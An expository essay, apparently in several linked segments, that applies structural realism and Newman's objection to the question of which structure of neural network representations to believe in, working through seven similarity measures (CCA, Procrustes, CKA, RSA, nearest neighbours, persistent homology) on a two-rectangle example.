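# Which structure of a neural network's representations should a structural realist believe in?

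## Structural realism and the problem of saying which structure

Structural realism is the view in the philosophy of science that scientists know the structure of the unobservable world, meaning the relations between things, but not what those things are in themselves. Some structural realists go further and hold that only structure exists. The debate developed around physics, but the view also applies to artificial neural networks, which are programs that pass an input through layers of simple units called neurons, each of which outputs a number. Researchers compare the numbers inside one network with those inside another, or with recordings from a brain, and often conclude that the two share a structure.

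"Structure" can mean several things when researchers compare networks' representations. It can mean the distances between a network's responses to different inputs, the inner products of those responses (which depend on their lengths and the angles between them), which responses are neighbours, the holes and connected pieces of the shape they form, or how the output changes when someone alters the responses directly. Two networks can match on one of these and differ on another, so a realist about the structure of a network's internal states has to say which structure they mean.

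### The argument from theory change

John Worrall introduced the modern form of structural realism in 1989 to reconcile two opposing arguments. The first is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. The second is that scientists have discarded many theories that were successful in their day, and present theories are no different in kind, so we should expect them to be discarded too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) explains how Worrall used the history of optics to try to accommodate both arguments.

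In the early nineteenth century Augustin Fresnel took light to be a vibration in an elastic solid, the ether. From this he derived equations for how much light a surface reflects and how much it lets through. For light vibrating at right angles to the plane containing the incoming and reflected rays, arriving at angle *i* and refracted to angle *r*, the reflected wave has sin(*i* − *r*)/sin(*i* + *r*) times the amplitude of the incoming one, apart from the sign. James Clerk Maxwell's later theory replaced the elastic solid with the electromagnetic field, yet the same equation follows from it. The only difference is that the amplitude is now the strength of an electric field instead of a displacement of the ether. Worrall concluded that Fresnel's predictions came out true because he was right about the structure of light, even though he was wrong about its nature.

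Philosophers dispute how far one can generalise from optics. Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, report the complaint that equations seldom survive intact. Worrall accepts this but replies that an old equation usually survives as a limiting case of a new one, as Newton's does within general relativity. Michael Redhead, a supporter of structural realism, doubts that this is always enough. In the move from quantum to classical mechanics, quantities for which the order of multiplication matters become quantities for which it does not, and it is hard to call that the same structure. Whether structure survives even in these cases depends on what one counts as structure.

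James Ladyman distinguished two forms of the view in 1998. On the epistemic form, things have natures of their own, but we know only how they are related. On the ontic form, structure is fundamental. Its most radical defenders deny that individual things exist, while moderate ones, such as Michael Esfeld, accept things but hold that all their properties are relations to other things. The usual objection to the radical version is that a relation needs something to relate. Ontic structural realists reply that the things related may themselves turn out to be relational structures, and they point to quantum particles, which can share all their properties and still be two particles. Neither form settles which relations make up the structure.

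### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell held an extreme epistemic version of structural realism in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). He argued that we are acquainted with our own perceptions and can infer that their causes stand in relations with the same logical form, but that we can know nothing else about those relations. A year later the mathematician M. H. A. Newman published an objection that structural realists have had to answer since.

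Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, first defined sameness of structure. Two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired off so that any two members of the first are related exactly when their partners in the second are. His illustration was a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although its dots and lines don't resemble people or acquaintance.

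Suppose four people know each other in a ring, so that A knows B, B knows C, C knows D, D knows A, and the other two pairs are strangers. Four people form six pairs, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of acquaintance, and only three of them are rings. Learning that *acquaintance* forms a ring among these four therefore rules out 61 possibilities. On Russell's account, however, we may not name the relation. We may assert only that *some* relation forms a ring among them. But Russell defined a relation as the collection of pairs it holds between. If any four objects are numbered from 1 to 4, the pairs 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1 make up a relation that forms a ring. This relation exists whatever the objects are, so the assertion rules out none of the 64 patterns. The same procedure can give any structure to a collection of objects, as Newman put it, "provided there are the right number of them".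 If we know only structure, we can discover only how many things are in the unobserved world.

Newman showed that it does little good to dismiss such a relation as fictitious, meaning that nothing unites its pairs except our having listed them. If four events are called *a*, *α*, *β* and *γ*, we can list the pairs that join *a* to each of the others. Each pair consists of events named by letters of different alphabets, so the relation is silly but not fictitious. A defender would then have to distinguish important relations from trivial ones, and Newman could see no way to do this when we know only where the relations hold. He concluded that we must have direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as causal proximity. Russell conceded in a letter that he had been wrong to say that we know only structure.

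William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman revived the objection in 1985 and applied it to the Ramsey sentence, which many epistemic structural realists use. A theory's Ramsey sentence replaces each term for something unobservable with "some property" or "some relation". For example, "Radium atoms that decay make a Geiger counter click" becomes "there are two properties such that whatever has both makes a Geiger counter click". The Ramsey sentence has the same observable consequences as the original theory. Frigg and Votsis explain that it is true exactly when the theory has a model, meaning a mathematical structure that satisfies it, which matches the observable facts and contains the right number of unobservable things. They also warn that, contrary to a common claim, true observable consequences and the right number of unobservable things do not guarantee a true Ramsey sentence, because the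 theory may have no single model that meets both conditions.

### Replies to the objection

One group of replies limits which relations count. David Lewis had argued that some relations are natural and others gerrymandered, and if "some relation" covers only natural ones, Newman's listed pairs are excluded. Melia and Saatsi (2006), in *Ramseyfication and theoretical content*, examined this restriction along with restrictions to intrinsic, qualitative, contingent and causal properties. Frigg and Votsis report that Melia and Saatsi found all of these restrictions inadequate. Ideas about which kinds are natural have changed over time, which is the problem structural realism was meant to avoid. Melia and Saatsi preferred to enrich the language of the theory with expressions such as "it is physically necessary that" and "is correlated by law with". This helps because a listed set of pairs may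 have the right pattern without being tied to anything by law. However, the theory leaves these expressions undefined.

Demopoulos (2011), in *Three Views of Theoretical Knowledge*, opposed restricting the relations to natural ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes two reasons to him. First, a theory can make significant claims about relations that are not natural, and the restriction would discard them. Second, what we learn from a theory with its terms left in place does not depend on our believing that those terms pick out natural relations, so naturalness cannot be what is lost when we replace the theory with its Ramsey sentence. Dewar (2017), in *Ramsey equivalence*, raises a different problem. If Ramsey sentences captured structure, two theories would have the same structure exactly when their Ramsey sentences were logically equivalent. He argues that this test is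 implausible even on a semantics that allows a narrower range of relations.

Ladyman and Don Ross, who defend the ontic form, reject the premise that a relation is a set of pairs. They believe in modal structure, which concerns what would happen and what must happen, and a list of pairs doesn't determine either. This blocks Newman's construction, provided one can say what modal structure adds to the pairs. Steven French and Ladyman had earlier suggested that the problem disappears once we treat theories as families of models rather than as sentences. That reply looks weaker, because Peter Ainsworth pointed out that Newman's original argument does not mention sentences, and proved that the model-based version leads to the same result.

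Others doubt that the result is so damaging. Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, compares it with counting. Arithmetic alone gives the sum of 133 and 123, but someone who counts two heaps of that many objects and gets 256 has still learned something about the heaps. Likewise, set theory supplies every structure of a given size, but we need observation to find which one belongs to a given system. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, traces the dispute to two readings of what Russell thought we know. On the first, we know only that some relations or other satisfy the theory, which tells us only how many objects there are. On the second, we know one particular structure, up to a relabelling of its members, which is far from trivial. The second reading needs something to attach the structure to the system, and neural networks differ from Russell's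 unperceived events in this respect.

### Representations and the groups that act on them

A layer's representation is a table of how strongly each of its neurons responds to each of a set of inputs. These response strengths are called activations. The table has one column per neuron and one row per condition, which is either a single input or a group of inputs averaged together. If the layer has *p* neurons, each condition is a point in a space of *p* dimensions.

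One can specify this table's structure using an idea that Felix Klein proposed for geometry in 1872. Klein characterised each of the several geometries then in use by the transformations that preserve the properties it studies. Euclidean geometry studies properties that don't depend on a figure's position or orientation, such as lengths and angles. Projective geometry also allows the distortion that comes from viewing a figure at a slant, which changes lengths and angles but keeps straight lines straight. The transformations must form a group, which means that doing nothing is one of them, each can be undone, and performing two in succession is also a transformation in the group. The structure of a figure is then whatever every transformation in the group leaves unchanged. Physicists have reasoned in the same way. Max Born, for example, wrote that what suggests reality is "always some kind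 of invariance of a structure".

A representation's invariance group is the set of transformations of the table that one treats as changing nothing that matters. A larger group leaves less structure. The most common groups are nested, each containing the one before.

| Transformations that make no difference | What remains |
|---|---|
| Permutations of the neurons | The columns of the table, in no particular order |
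| Orthogonal transformations (rotations and reflections) | All distances between conditions and all angles |
| Invertible linear transformations, which may stretch some directions more than others | Which conditions are weighted sums of others, and what a weighted sum of neurons can pick out |
| Continuous transformations with a continuous inverse | The connected pieces and holes of a continuous shape |
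| All one-to-one transformations | Which conditions coincide, and so how many are distinct |

Many researchers also ignore isotropic scaling, which multiplies every activation by the same positive number. Only the ratios of distances then count as structure.

On the second rung, the group and the structure correspond exactly. If *X* is the table, the inner products between all pairs of conditions form the Gram matrix, *XX*ᵀ. An orthogonal transformation *Q* turns *X* into *XQ*, and since *QQ*ᵀ is the identity, the Gram matrix doesn't change. Conversely, if two tables with the same number of neurons have the same Gram matrix, some orthogonal transformation turns one into the other. This makes the Gram matrix a complete invariant of the group, so believing in the Gram matrix is the same commitment as holding that rotations and reflections make no difference.

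Newman's result returns at the bottom of the ladder, where any one-to-one transformation is permitted. Suppose a layer has two neurons and its responses to four conditions sit at the corners of a square. Each condition has two nearest neighbours, so the relation "is nearest to" forms a ring, like the four acquaintances. In a second two-neuron layer, one condition sits at the centre of a triangle formed by the other three, which is the pattern Newman drew for *a*, *α*, *β* and *γ*. A permitted transformation can map each of the first four points to its counterpart in the second layer and match the remaining points of the plane in any one-to-one way. Someone who accepts this group of transformations must therefore say that the two layers have the same structure. The same method works for any two tables of four distinct conditions, so the only structure left is the number of conditions.

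The collapse can also happen on higher rungs. If the rows of a table are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, an invertible linear transformation can carry them to any other independent set of the same size. A thousand images shown to a layer of four thousand neurons may well meet this condition, and then the third rung also preserves only the number of conditions. Continuous transformations preserve no more of a finite table, because in two or more dimensions any set of distinct points can slide to any other distinct positions without colliding. Connected pieces and holes belong to a shape that the points are supposed to sample, and reconstructing that shape requires further information, usually distances.

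### Which relations matter

Russell's unperceived events and the relations between them are hidden, but an experimenter with access to a network can read off each activation exactly and compute any distance or angle from the activations. The statement that two conditions lie 3.2 apart is about a specific, named relation, and Newman allowed that structural statements of this kind can be informative. But one object can still have several structures that do not match each other, a difficulty Roman Frigg has raised about structural realism in general. Frigg and Votsis consider the reply that there is one true structure for each perspective, and they leave open whether this view is strong enough to count as realism. For a network, the perspectives are the rungs of the ladder. Choosing a rung limits which relations count, much as Lewis's restriction to natural relations does. Demopoulos's first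 point applies to this choice, since a statement about a single neuron may be true and useful even if one has decided that rotations make no difference.

Machine-learning researchers rarely discuss their choice in these terms. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, classified the implicit positions of five papers. Three treated structure as something that people construct for their own purposes, one as eliminating individual components in favour of relations, and one as abstract and mathematical. Culcu classified none as structural realist, but five papers can show very little. Even if one paper in five were structural realist, a random sample of five would contain none about a third of the time. This sample was not random, since Culcu chose the papers partly for being accessible to a single reader, who also did all the coding. They include a survey of interpretability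 methods and a paper on explainable reinforcement learning, so they are poor evidence about researchers who specialise in comparing representations.

A network's function can give reasons for choosing a group. The next layer usually takes weighted sums of a layer's activations, so one can apply any invertible linear transformation to the activations, apply its inverse to the next layer's weights, and get the same output for every input. This is a reason to choose the third rung. But most layers produce their activations by applying a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and rotating before this step generally gives a different result from rotating after it. Permuting the neurons gives the same result either way, and in some networks so does rescaling each neuron separately. The network's function therefore supports different groups depending on whether one considers how a layer's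 activations are produced or how the next layer uses them.

Training offers another reason to distinguish rotation from uneven stretching. Plain gradient descent adjusts the weights step by step to reduce error. It takes an equivalent course if one rotates a layer's inputs and rotates its starting weights to match. Stretching the inputs unevenly changes that course, even if one adjusts the starting weights to compensate. So if a representation's structure includes whatever affects further learning, uneven stretching changes that structure but rotation doesn't.

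We can also train the same architecture several times from different random initial weights and look for structure that recurs. This is the closest analogue to Worrall's argument, with networks in place of successive theories. Used alone, this test favours the weakest structure, because all networks that keep the same inputs distinct have the same number of distinct representations. Agreement is evidence only if the same measure can also distinguish networks that differ in some way we care about.

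That is a reason to look at behaviour, for instance at whether networks that are close on some measure also make similar errors on unfamiliar inputs. Such a test can show that a structure carries information about what a network does, but not that the network uses that information. To address this gap, an experimenter can intervene by setting part of the activations to chosen values and observing the output. This bears directly on the modal question of what would happen if the activations were different. Interventions provide the evidence closest to what Ladyman and Ross mean by structure, but they require a limit on how freely one may re-describe the activations, because otherwise almost any algorithm can be matched to almost any network.

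## One change to a representation, scored by seven measures

Suppose a layer has two neurons and we record their activations for four conditions. With one neuron on each axis, the conditions sit at the corners of a rectangle, with A at (0, 0), B at (2, 0), C at (0, 1) and D at (2, 1). In a second layer, the neuron on the vertical axis responds three times as strongly, so C sits at (0, 3) and D at (2, 3). The first rectangle is wide and the second is tall. An invertible linear transformation turns one into the other, but no orthogonal transformation does, even with isotropic scaling.

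Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, survey more than thirty measures for comparing two such tables. Seven common ones give very different results for this pair. Six produce scores ranging from 0 to 1, and the seventh produces a record of loops instead of a score.

Most of the calculations first centre each table by subtracting each neuron's mean over the conditions. This removes the effect of a translation, which adds the same amounts to every condition. After centring, the horizontal neuron has the values −1, 1, −1, 1 in both layers. The vertical neuron has −½, −½, ½, ½ in the wide rectangle and three times those values in the tall one. *X* is the centred table for the wide rectangle and *Y* is the one for the tall. Multiplying the columns together gives three small tables, whose off-diagonal entries are all zero because the two neurons are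 uncorrelated.

| Product | Horizontal neuron | Vertical neuron |
|---|---|---|
| *X*ᵀ*X* | 4 | 1 |
| *Y*ᵀ*Y* | 4 | 9 |
| *X*ᵀ*Y* | 4 | 3 |

### Aligning the neurons

CCA looks for a weighted sum of the first layer's neurons and a weighted sum of the second layer's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible across conditions. That correlation is ρ₁. It then looks for the next best pair, uncorrelated with the pair already found, and so on up to the number of neurons *p*. Mean CCA is the average:

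(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ*ₚ*) / *p*

The two horizontal neurons have a correlation of 1, and so do the two vertical neurons, because one is three times the other. Mean CCA is therefore 1, and it would still be 1 if the stretch were a thousandfold. Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, show that CCA amounts to whitening both tables and then finding the best rotation between them. Whitening rescales a table so that it varies equally in every direction, which turns both rectangles into the same square.

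Procrustes distance omits the whitening. It is the smallest value of ‖*X* − *YQ*‖ over all orthogonal transformations *Q*, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Multiplying out the square gives

‖*X* − *YQ*‖² = ‖*X*‖² + ‖*Y*‖² − 2 tr(*X*ᵀ*YQ*)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries, so the best *Q* is the one that makes the last term largest. Here tr(*X*ᵀ*YQ*) is 4*q*₁₁ + 3*q*₂₂. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the maximum is 7, reached by not rotating at all. In general the maximum is the sum of the singular values of *X*ᵀ*Y*, which mathematicians call its nuclear norm and write ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖∗.

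Since ‖*X*‖² = 4 + 1 = 5 and ‖*Y*‖² = 4 + 9 = 13, the squared distance is 5 + 13 − 14 = 4 and the distance is 2. We can check this on the drawing: once both rectangles are centred, each of the four corners lies exactly 1 from its counterpart, and √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. To get a similarity that does not depend on overall size, one divides the nuclear norm by the sizes of the two tables:

‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖∗ / (‖*X*‖ ‖*Y*‖) = 7/√65 ≈ 0.87

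### Comparing tables of pairs

The other measures never match neurons with neurons. They describe each layer by how its conditions relate to one another and compare the two descriptions. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA to this field. A kernel is a function that gives the similarity of two conditions. If *K* and *L* are the tables of kernel values for the two layers, and *H* is the matrix that subtracts means, then

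CKA = tr(*KHLH*) / √( tr(*KHKH*) · tr(*LHLH*) )

This is the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables, treated as long lists of numbers. Linear CKA uses the inner product as its kernel, so the tables are Gram matrices, and the formula reduces to

‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖) = (16 + 9) / √(17 × 97) = 25/√1649 ≈ 0.62

The Gram matrices give the same result. In the wide rectangle, A's inner products with A, B, C and D are 1.25, −0.75, 0.75 and −1.25. In the tall one they are 3.25, 1.25, −1.25 and −3.25. Multiplying each number in the first list by the corresponding number in the second and adding the products gives 6.25. The other three rows of each matrix contain the same numbers in a different order, so the total for all four rows is 25. The score is low partly because A's inner products with B and C change sign between the two rectangles.

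RSA, which neuroscientists developed, compares tables of dissimilarity. It applies a chosen distance function to every pair of conditions in each layer, then correlates the two resulting lists. With Euclidean distance, the six distances between the four conditions form three pairs of equal values. When the distances are ranked, tied distances each receive the average of their ranks.

| Pairs | Wide: distance | Wide: rank | Tall: distance | Tall: rank |
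|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–C and B–D | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| A–B and C–D | 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| A–D and B–C | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 5.5 | √13 ≈ 3.61 | 5.5 |

Spearman's rank correlation is the ordinary correlation between the ranks. The average rank is 3.5, so the wide rectangle's ranks deviate from it by −2, 0 and 2, and the tall one's by 0, −2 and 2. Each deviation occurs twice. The products of the paired deviations add up to 8, and the squared deviations add up to 16 for each rectangle, so the score is 8/16 = 0.50. All of the agreement comes from the diagonals, which are the longest distances in both rectangles. Correlating the distances themselves instead of their ranks gives a score of only 0.04.

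### Neighbours and loops

Mutual nearest neighbours uses only the closest conditions. Let *N*ₓ(*i*) be the set of the *k* conditions nearest to condition *i* in the first layer, and *N*ᵧ(*i*) the corresponding set in the second. With *n* conditions the score is

(1/*nk*) · Σᵢ | *N*ₓ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᵧ(*i*) |

With *k* = 1, the nearest neighbours in the wide rectangle are A and C, and B and D, while in the tall one they are A and B, and C and D. No condition keeps the same nearest neighbour, so the score is 0. With *k* = 2 it would be 1, because each condition's two nearest neighbours are the adjacent corners in both rectangles.

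Persistent homology uses a distance threshold *t* instead of a fixed number of neighbours. At each threshold, we join any two conditions whose distance is at most *t* and fill in every triangle whose three sides are present. As we raise *t* from zero, we record when separate pieces merge and when loops appear and vanish. In *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) treat the graph of neighbours at a single threshold and the full table of distances as two ends of a range.

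In the wide rectangle, the short sides appear at *t* = 1 and join the four pieces into two. At *t* = 2 the long sides appear and join those two into a loop. At *t* = √5 the diagonals appear, every triangle is filled, and the loop vanishes. In the tall rectangle, the four pieces become two at *t* = 2, and the loop appears at *t* = 3 and vanishes at *t* = √13.

Both rectangles therefore have one loop, but it appears and disappears at different thresholds in each. They match if one only counts loops. The Geometry Score, which Klabunde and colleagues include in their survey, instead compares the shares of a range of thresholds at which there are no loops, one loop, and so on. If the range ends at the longest distance, the loop exists for about 11% of it in the wide rectangle and 17% in the tall one.

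### The structure that rotations preserve

Several of the measures use exactly the same information about the two layers, so a difference in their scores need not reflect a disagreement about what the layers have in common. We can show this by proving that the centred Gram matrix is a complete invariant for orthogonal transformations, and that it and the table of Euclidean distances determine each other.

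We have already seen that an orthogonal transformation never changes the Gram matrix. For the converse, suppose two tables with the same number of neurons have the same Gram matrix. Write *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* for their rows. We build the required transformation by sending each *xᵢ* to *yᵢ*, and each weighted sum Σ *cᵢxᵢ* to the sum Σ *cᵢyᵢ* with the same weights. The squared length of a weighted sum depends only on the weights and the Gram matrix, since

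‖Σ *cᵢxᵢ*‖² = Σ *cᵢcⱼ* (*xᵢ* · *xⱼ*) = Σ *cᵢcⱼ* (*yᵢ* · *yⱼ*) = ‖Σ *cᵢyᵢ*‖²

The rule is therefore consistent. If two sets of weights give the same point in the first layer, the difference between the sums has length zero there, so it has length zero in the second layer too. The rule also preserves all lengths, and hence all angles. So far it is defined only on the part of the space that the rows span. That part has the same dimension in both layers, so both have the same number of directions perpendicular to it, and any rotation can match them up. This gives an orthogonal transformation of the whole space that turns *X* into *Y*. If one layer has fewer neurons, we can first add columns of zeros to its table, which changes no inner product.

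Getting from the Gram matrix *G* to the distances is simple:

*dᵢⱼ*² = *Gᵢᵢ* + *Gⱼⱼ* − 2*Gᵢⱼ*

The reverse step is less obvious, because a distance involves only two conditions, while an inner product of centred rows also involves the centre. Alvarez (2026) writes out the proof in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*. From each entry in the table of squared distances, we subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, add back the mean of the whole table, and multiply by −½. This cancels the squared lengths and leaves the centred inner products. In the wide rectangle, A's squared distances to A, B, C and D are 0, 4, 1 and 5. Every row, every column and the whole table have a mean of 2.5, so we subtract 2.5 from each entry and multiply by −½. This gives 1.25, −0.75, 0.75 and −1.25, as before.

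Linear CKA, Gaussian CKA, Procrustes distance and RSA with Euclidean distance are therefore all functions of one structure, which we can write as either inner products or distances. This is surprising for Procrustes distance, because its definition involves a search over rotations. However, *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023) shows that it equals the Bures distance between the two centred Gram matrices. Physicists compute the Bures distance for quantum states, and its formula contains no rotation.

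A realist who believes in the distances between conditions is therefore committed to the same structure whichever of these four measures they use. The scores of 0.87, 0.62 and 0.50 differ because the measures use different rules to grade two structures that only partly agree.

### Different grades for the same mismatch

For these rectangles, linear CKA, Procrustes similarity and CCA use the same formula with different weights. The sums of squares for the two neurons are 4 and 1 in the wide rectangle and 4 and 9 in the tall one. Linear CKA multiplies each neuron's sums across the two layers, adds the products and normalizes the result, giving (4 × 4 + 1 × 9)/√(17 × 97). Replacing every sum of squares with its square root gives the Procrustes similarity, (2 × 2 + 1 × 3)/√(5 × 13). Replacing each with 1 gives the CCA score, (1 + 1)/√(2 × 2) = 1. Measures that give more weight to directions in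 which activations vary widely have lower scores here, because the two layers vary most in different directions.

The formula works because the layers' main directions of variation separate the conditions in the same ways, left from right and bottom from top. Harvey and colleagues prove that when the directions don't line up, the square-root version gives only a lower bound on Procrustes similarity. They also derive limits on how far Procrustes similarity and linear CKA can diverge. For layers that vary in only two directions and have a linear CKA of 0.62, those limits allow any Procrustes similarity above about 0.55. They conclude that the two measures are not interchangeable in practice.

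Centring the table of distances also changes the score. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, shows that linear CKA is identical to a form of RSA that takes squared Euclidean distances, centres both tables by rows and columns, and computes the cosine between them. For our rectangles this gives 0.62 again. Without the centring, the cosine rises to 0.85. Distances are never negative, so two uncentred tables point in broadly similar directions whatever the layers are like. Williams shows that for three conditions in a plane the uncentred score can't fall below a third, even where linear CKA is 0.

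A Gaussian kernel changes the grading more drastically. It gives two conditions at distance *d* a similarity of exp(−*d*²/2σ²), where the bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of each layer's median distance. The median distance is 2 in the wide rectangle and 3 in the tall one.

We can compute the score by hand because the rectangle is symmetric. After centring, each table of kernel values is a sum of three contrasts: left against right, bottom against top, and one diagonal pair against the other. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the kernel values for a horizontal side, a vertical side and a diagonal. The strengths of the contrasts are, in order, 1 − *a* + *b* − *c*, 1 + *a* − *b* − *c* and 1 − *a* − *b* + *c*. At the median bandwidth the wide rectangle has *a* = exp(−4/8) ≈ 0.607, *b* = exp(−1/8) ≈ 0.882 and *c* = exp(−5/8) ≈ 0.535,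 which gives the strengths in the second row below. CKA is the cosine between the two lists of strengths.

| Bandwidth, relative to the median distance | Contrasts in the wide rectangle | Contrasts in the tall rectangle | Gaussian CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.231, 0.058, 0.004 | 0.102, 0.229, 0.006 | 0.616 |
| 1 | 0.741, 0.189, 0.046 | 0.320, 0.709, 0.078 | 0.626 |
| ½ | 1.389, 0.447, 0.340 | 0.669, 1.220, 0.509 | 0.742 |
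| ¼ | 1.135, 0.865, 0.864 | 0.972, 1.028, 0.971 | 0.989 |

Halving the bandwidth from the median distance therefore moves the score from 0.63 to 0.74, although neither layer has changed.

At the top of the table the score is within a thousandth of linear CKA. Alvarez, in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit* (2022), proved that Gaussian CKA approaches linear CKA for every pair of representations as the bandwidth σ grows. When σ is large, exp(−*d*²/2σ²) is close to 1 − *d*²/2σ². Centring removes the constant 1 and leaves a multiple of the centred table of squared distances, which is equivalent to the Gram matrix. The approximation is good once σ is well above the longest distance, which is 1.12 times the median distance in the wide rectangle and 1.20 times in the tall one. In layers with many neurons the longest distance is often close to the median, which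 helps to explain why Kornblith and colleagues found that linear and Gaussian kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments.

At the bottom of the table, the score approaches 1 even if the layers' geometries differ. As σ shrinks, the similarity of any two distinct conditions goes to zero and each kernel matrix approaches the identity, so any two layers that keep the same conditions distinct score close to 1. This is Newman's result in a new form, since only the number of conditions remains of the structure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a small bandwidth as emphasising local structure over global geometry. That is right for moderately small values, but a bandwidth much shorter than the distances between neighbours leaves no local structure to compare.

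The bandwidth rule also affects the invariance group. If σ is a fraction of the median distance, doubling all activations also doubles σ, and the score stays the same. If σ is a fixed number, doubling the activations has the same effect as halving the bandwidth, so the score is no longer invariant to isotropic scaling.

### Measures that keep less

CCA uses less information than the Gram matrix, because whitening discards how much a layer varies in each direction. It keeps only the set of patterns across conditions that weighted sums of neurons can produce. With four conditions, two neurons can produce only some of the centred patterns, but three neurons can produce all of them if the conditions are in general position. Mean CCA between two such three-neuron layers is therefore 1 whatever the activations are. Kornblith and colleagues give this as one reason to prefer orthogonal invariance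 to linear invariance.

Rank correlation and nearest neighbours use only the order of the distances, not their sizes. Suppose we stretch the wide rectangle's vertical axis by 1.9 instead of 3. The vertical sides are still shorter than the horizontal ones, so the order is unchanged, and both rank-based RSA and mutual nearest neighbours give 1. At a stretch of 2.1, the vertical sides are longer than the horizontal ones. RSA falls to 0.50 and mutual nearest neighbours to 0, while linear CKA only declines from 0.88 to 0.83. An abrupt change in a score based on order may therefore come from a very small change in the layer.

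This information loss does not show up in the invariance group. In two or more dimensions, the only transformations of the whole space that preserve the order of distances for every set of points are rotations, reflections, translations and isotropic scalings, and linear CKA has the same group. But for our four conditions, many different rectangles have the same order of distances. So the structure a measure records depends on both its invariance group and whether it uses a complete invariant of that group or only part of one.

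Persistent homology ignores which condition is which. If B and C trade places in the wide rectangle, the pieces and loops appear and vanish at the same thresholds as before, although linear CKA between the original and relabelled versions is only 8/17, or about 0.47. Persistent homology does record the thresholds, so stretching the rectangle changes its output, even though stretching a continuous shape would not change its topology. In our example, only the number of loops stayed the same after the stretch, and with a finite set of points even that can change.

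### Correlation distance singles out a direction

RSA is a family of measures, and its invariance group depends on the distance function. Kriegeskorte and colleagues, who proposed RSA, computed dissimilarity from the Pearson correlation between two conditions' activations. For activation patterns *x* and *y* with means *x̄* and *ȳ* over the neurons, the correlation distance is 1 − *r*, where

*r* = Σⱼ (*xⱼ* − *x̄*)(*yⱼ* − *ȳ*) / √( Σⱼ (*xⱼ* − *x̄*)² · Σⱼ (*yⱼ* − *ȳ*)² )

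Each mean here is over the neurons for one condition, whereas CKA and Procrustes distance centre each neuron by its mean over the conditions. Subtracting the mean over neurons removes the part of a pattern that lies along (1, 1, …, 1), the direction in which all neurons become more active by the same amount. A general rotation changes which part of the pattern lies along that direction, so the subtraction removes a different part.

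Take B at (2, 0) and D at (2, 3) in the tall rectangle. Subtracting each condition's mean over the two neurons leaves (1, −1) for B and (−0.5, 0.5) for D. These point in opposite directions, so *r* = −1. A quarter turn anticlockwise moves B to (0, 2) and D to (−3, 2). Subtracting the means now leaves (−1, 1) and (−2.5, 2.5), which point in the same direction, so *r* = +1. The rotation takes the correlation distance from its maximum of 2 to its minimum of 0, but the Euclidean distance stays at 3. Translating the original points by adding 5 to the second neuron's activation for both conditions also changes *r* from −1 to +1. In an appendix, Klabunde and colleagues list Pearson correlation among the functions that rotations and translations leave unchanged, which this example contradicts. Condition A's correlation with any other condition is undefined, because its two activations are equal and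 subtracting their mean leaves only zeros.

An orthogonal transformation preserves correlation distance if and only if it keeps the direction (1, 1, …, 1) fixed or reverses it. Permutations of the neurons keep it fixed. Adding a constant to all of a condition's activations, or multiplying them by a positive number, also preserves correlation distance, even if the constant or multiplier differs between conditions. Those changes would alter Euclidean distances, so some changes preserve only correlation distance and others preserve only Euclidean distance. Someone who uses correlation distance has decided to ignore a condition's overall level of activity and the strength of its pattern, but to count some rotations as differences.

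The table gives each measure's invariance group and what it keeps, with correlation-distance RSA listed separately.

| Measure | Score for the two rectangles | Transformations that make no difference | What the measure keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1 | Invertible linear transformations and translations | Which patterns across conditions weighted sums of neurons can produce |
| Normalised Procrustes similarity | 0.87 | Orthogonal transformations, translations and isotropic scaling | The centred Gram matrix, up to scale |
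| Linear CKA | 0.62 | Orthogonal transformations, translations and isotropic scaling | The centred Gram matrix, up to scale |
| Gaussian CKA | 0.63 at the median bandwidth, 0.74 at half of it | Orthogonal transformations and translations; isotropic scaling if the bandwidth follows the median distance | All distances, with differences between long ones compressed |
| RSA, Euclidean distance and rank correlation | 0.50 | Orthogonal transformations, translations and isotropic scaling | The order of the distances |
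| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 1 | 0 | Orthogonal transformations, translations and isotropic scaling | Which condition is nearest to each |
| Persistent homology | One loop in each, at different thresholds | Orthogonal transformations and translations, and any relabelling of the conditions | The thresholds at which pieces merge and loops appear and vanish |
| RSA, correlation distance | Undefined, because of condition A | Orthogonal transformations that fix or reverse the direction (1, 1, …, 1); shifting all of a condition's activations equally or rescaling them | The angles between conditions after removing each one's mean over neurons |

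## Comparing networks trained from different starting points

Tripling one neuron's activations changes a representation according to some of the seven measures but not others. The difference matters when researchers train one architecture several times from different random weights to see which structure recurs. Kornblith and colleagues made the most explicit argument in machine learning about which transformations such a comparison should ignore. They wanted to ignore rotations but not uneven stretches, whereas *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) had ignored both.

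### Undoing a stretch in the next layer

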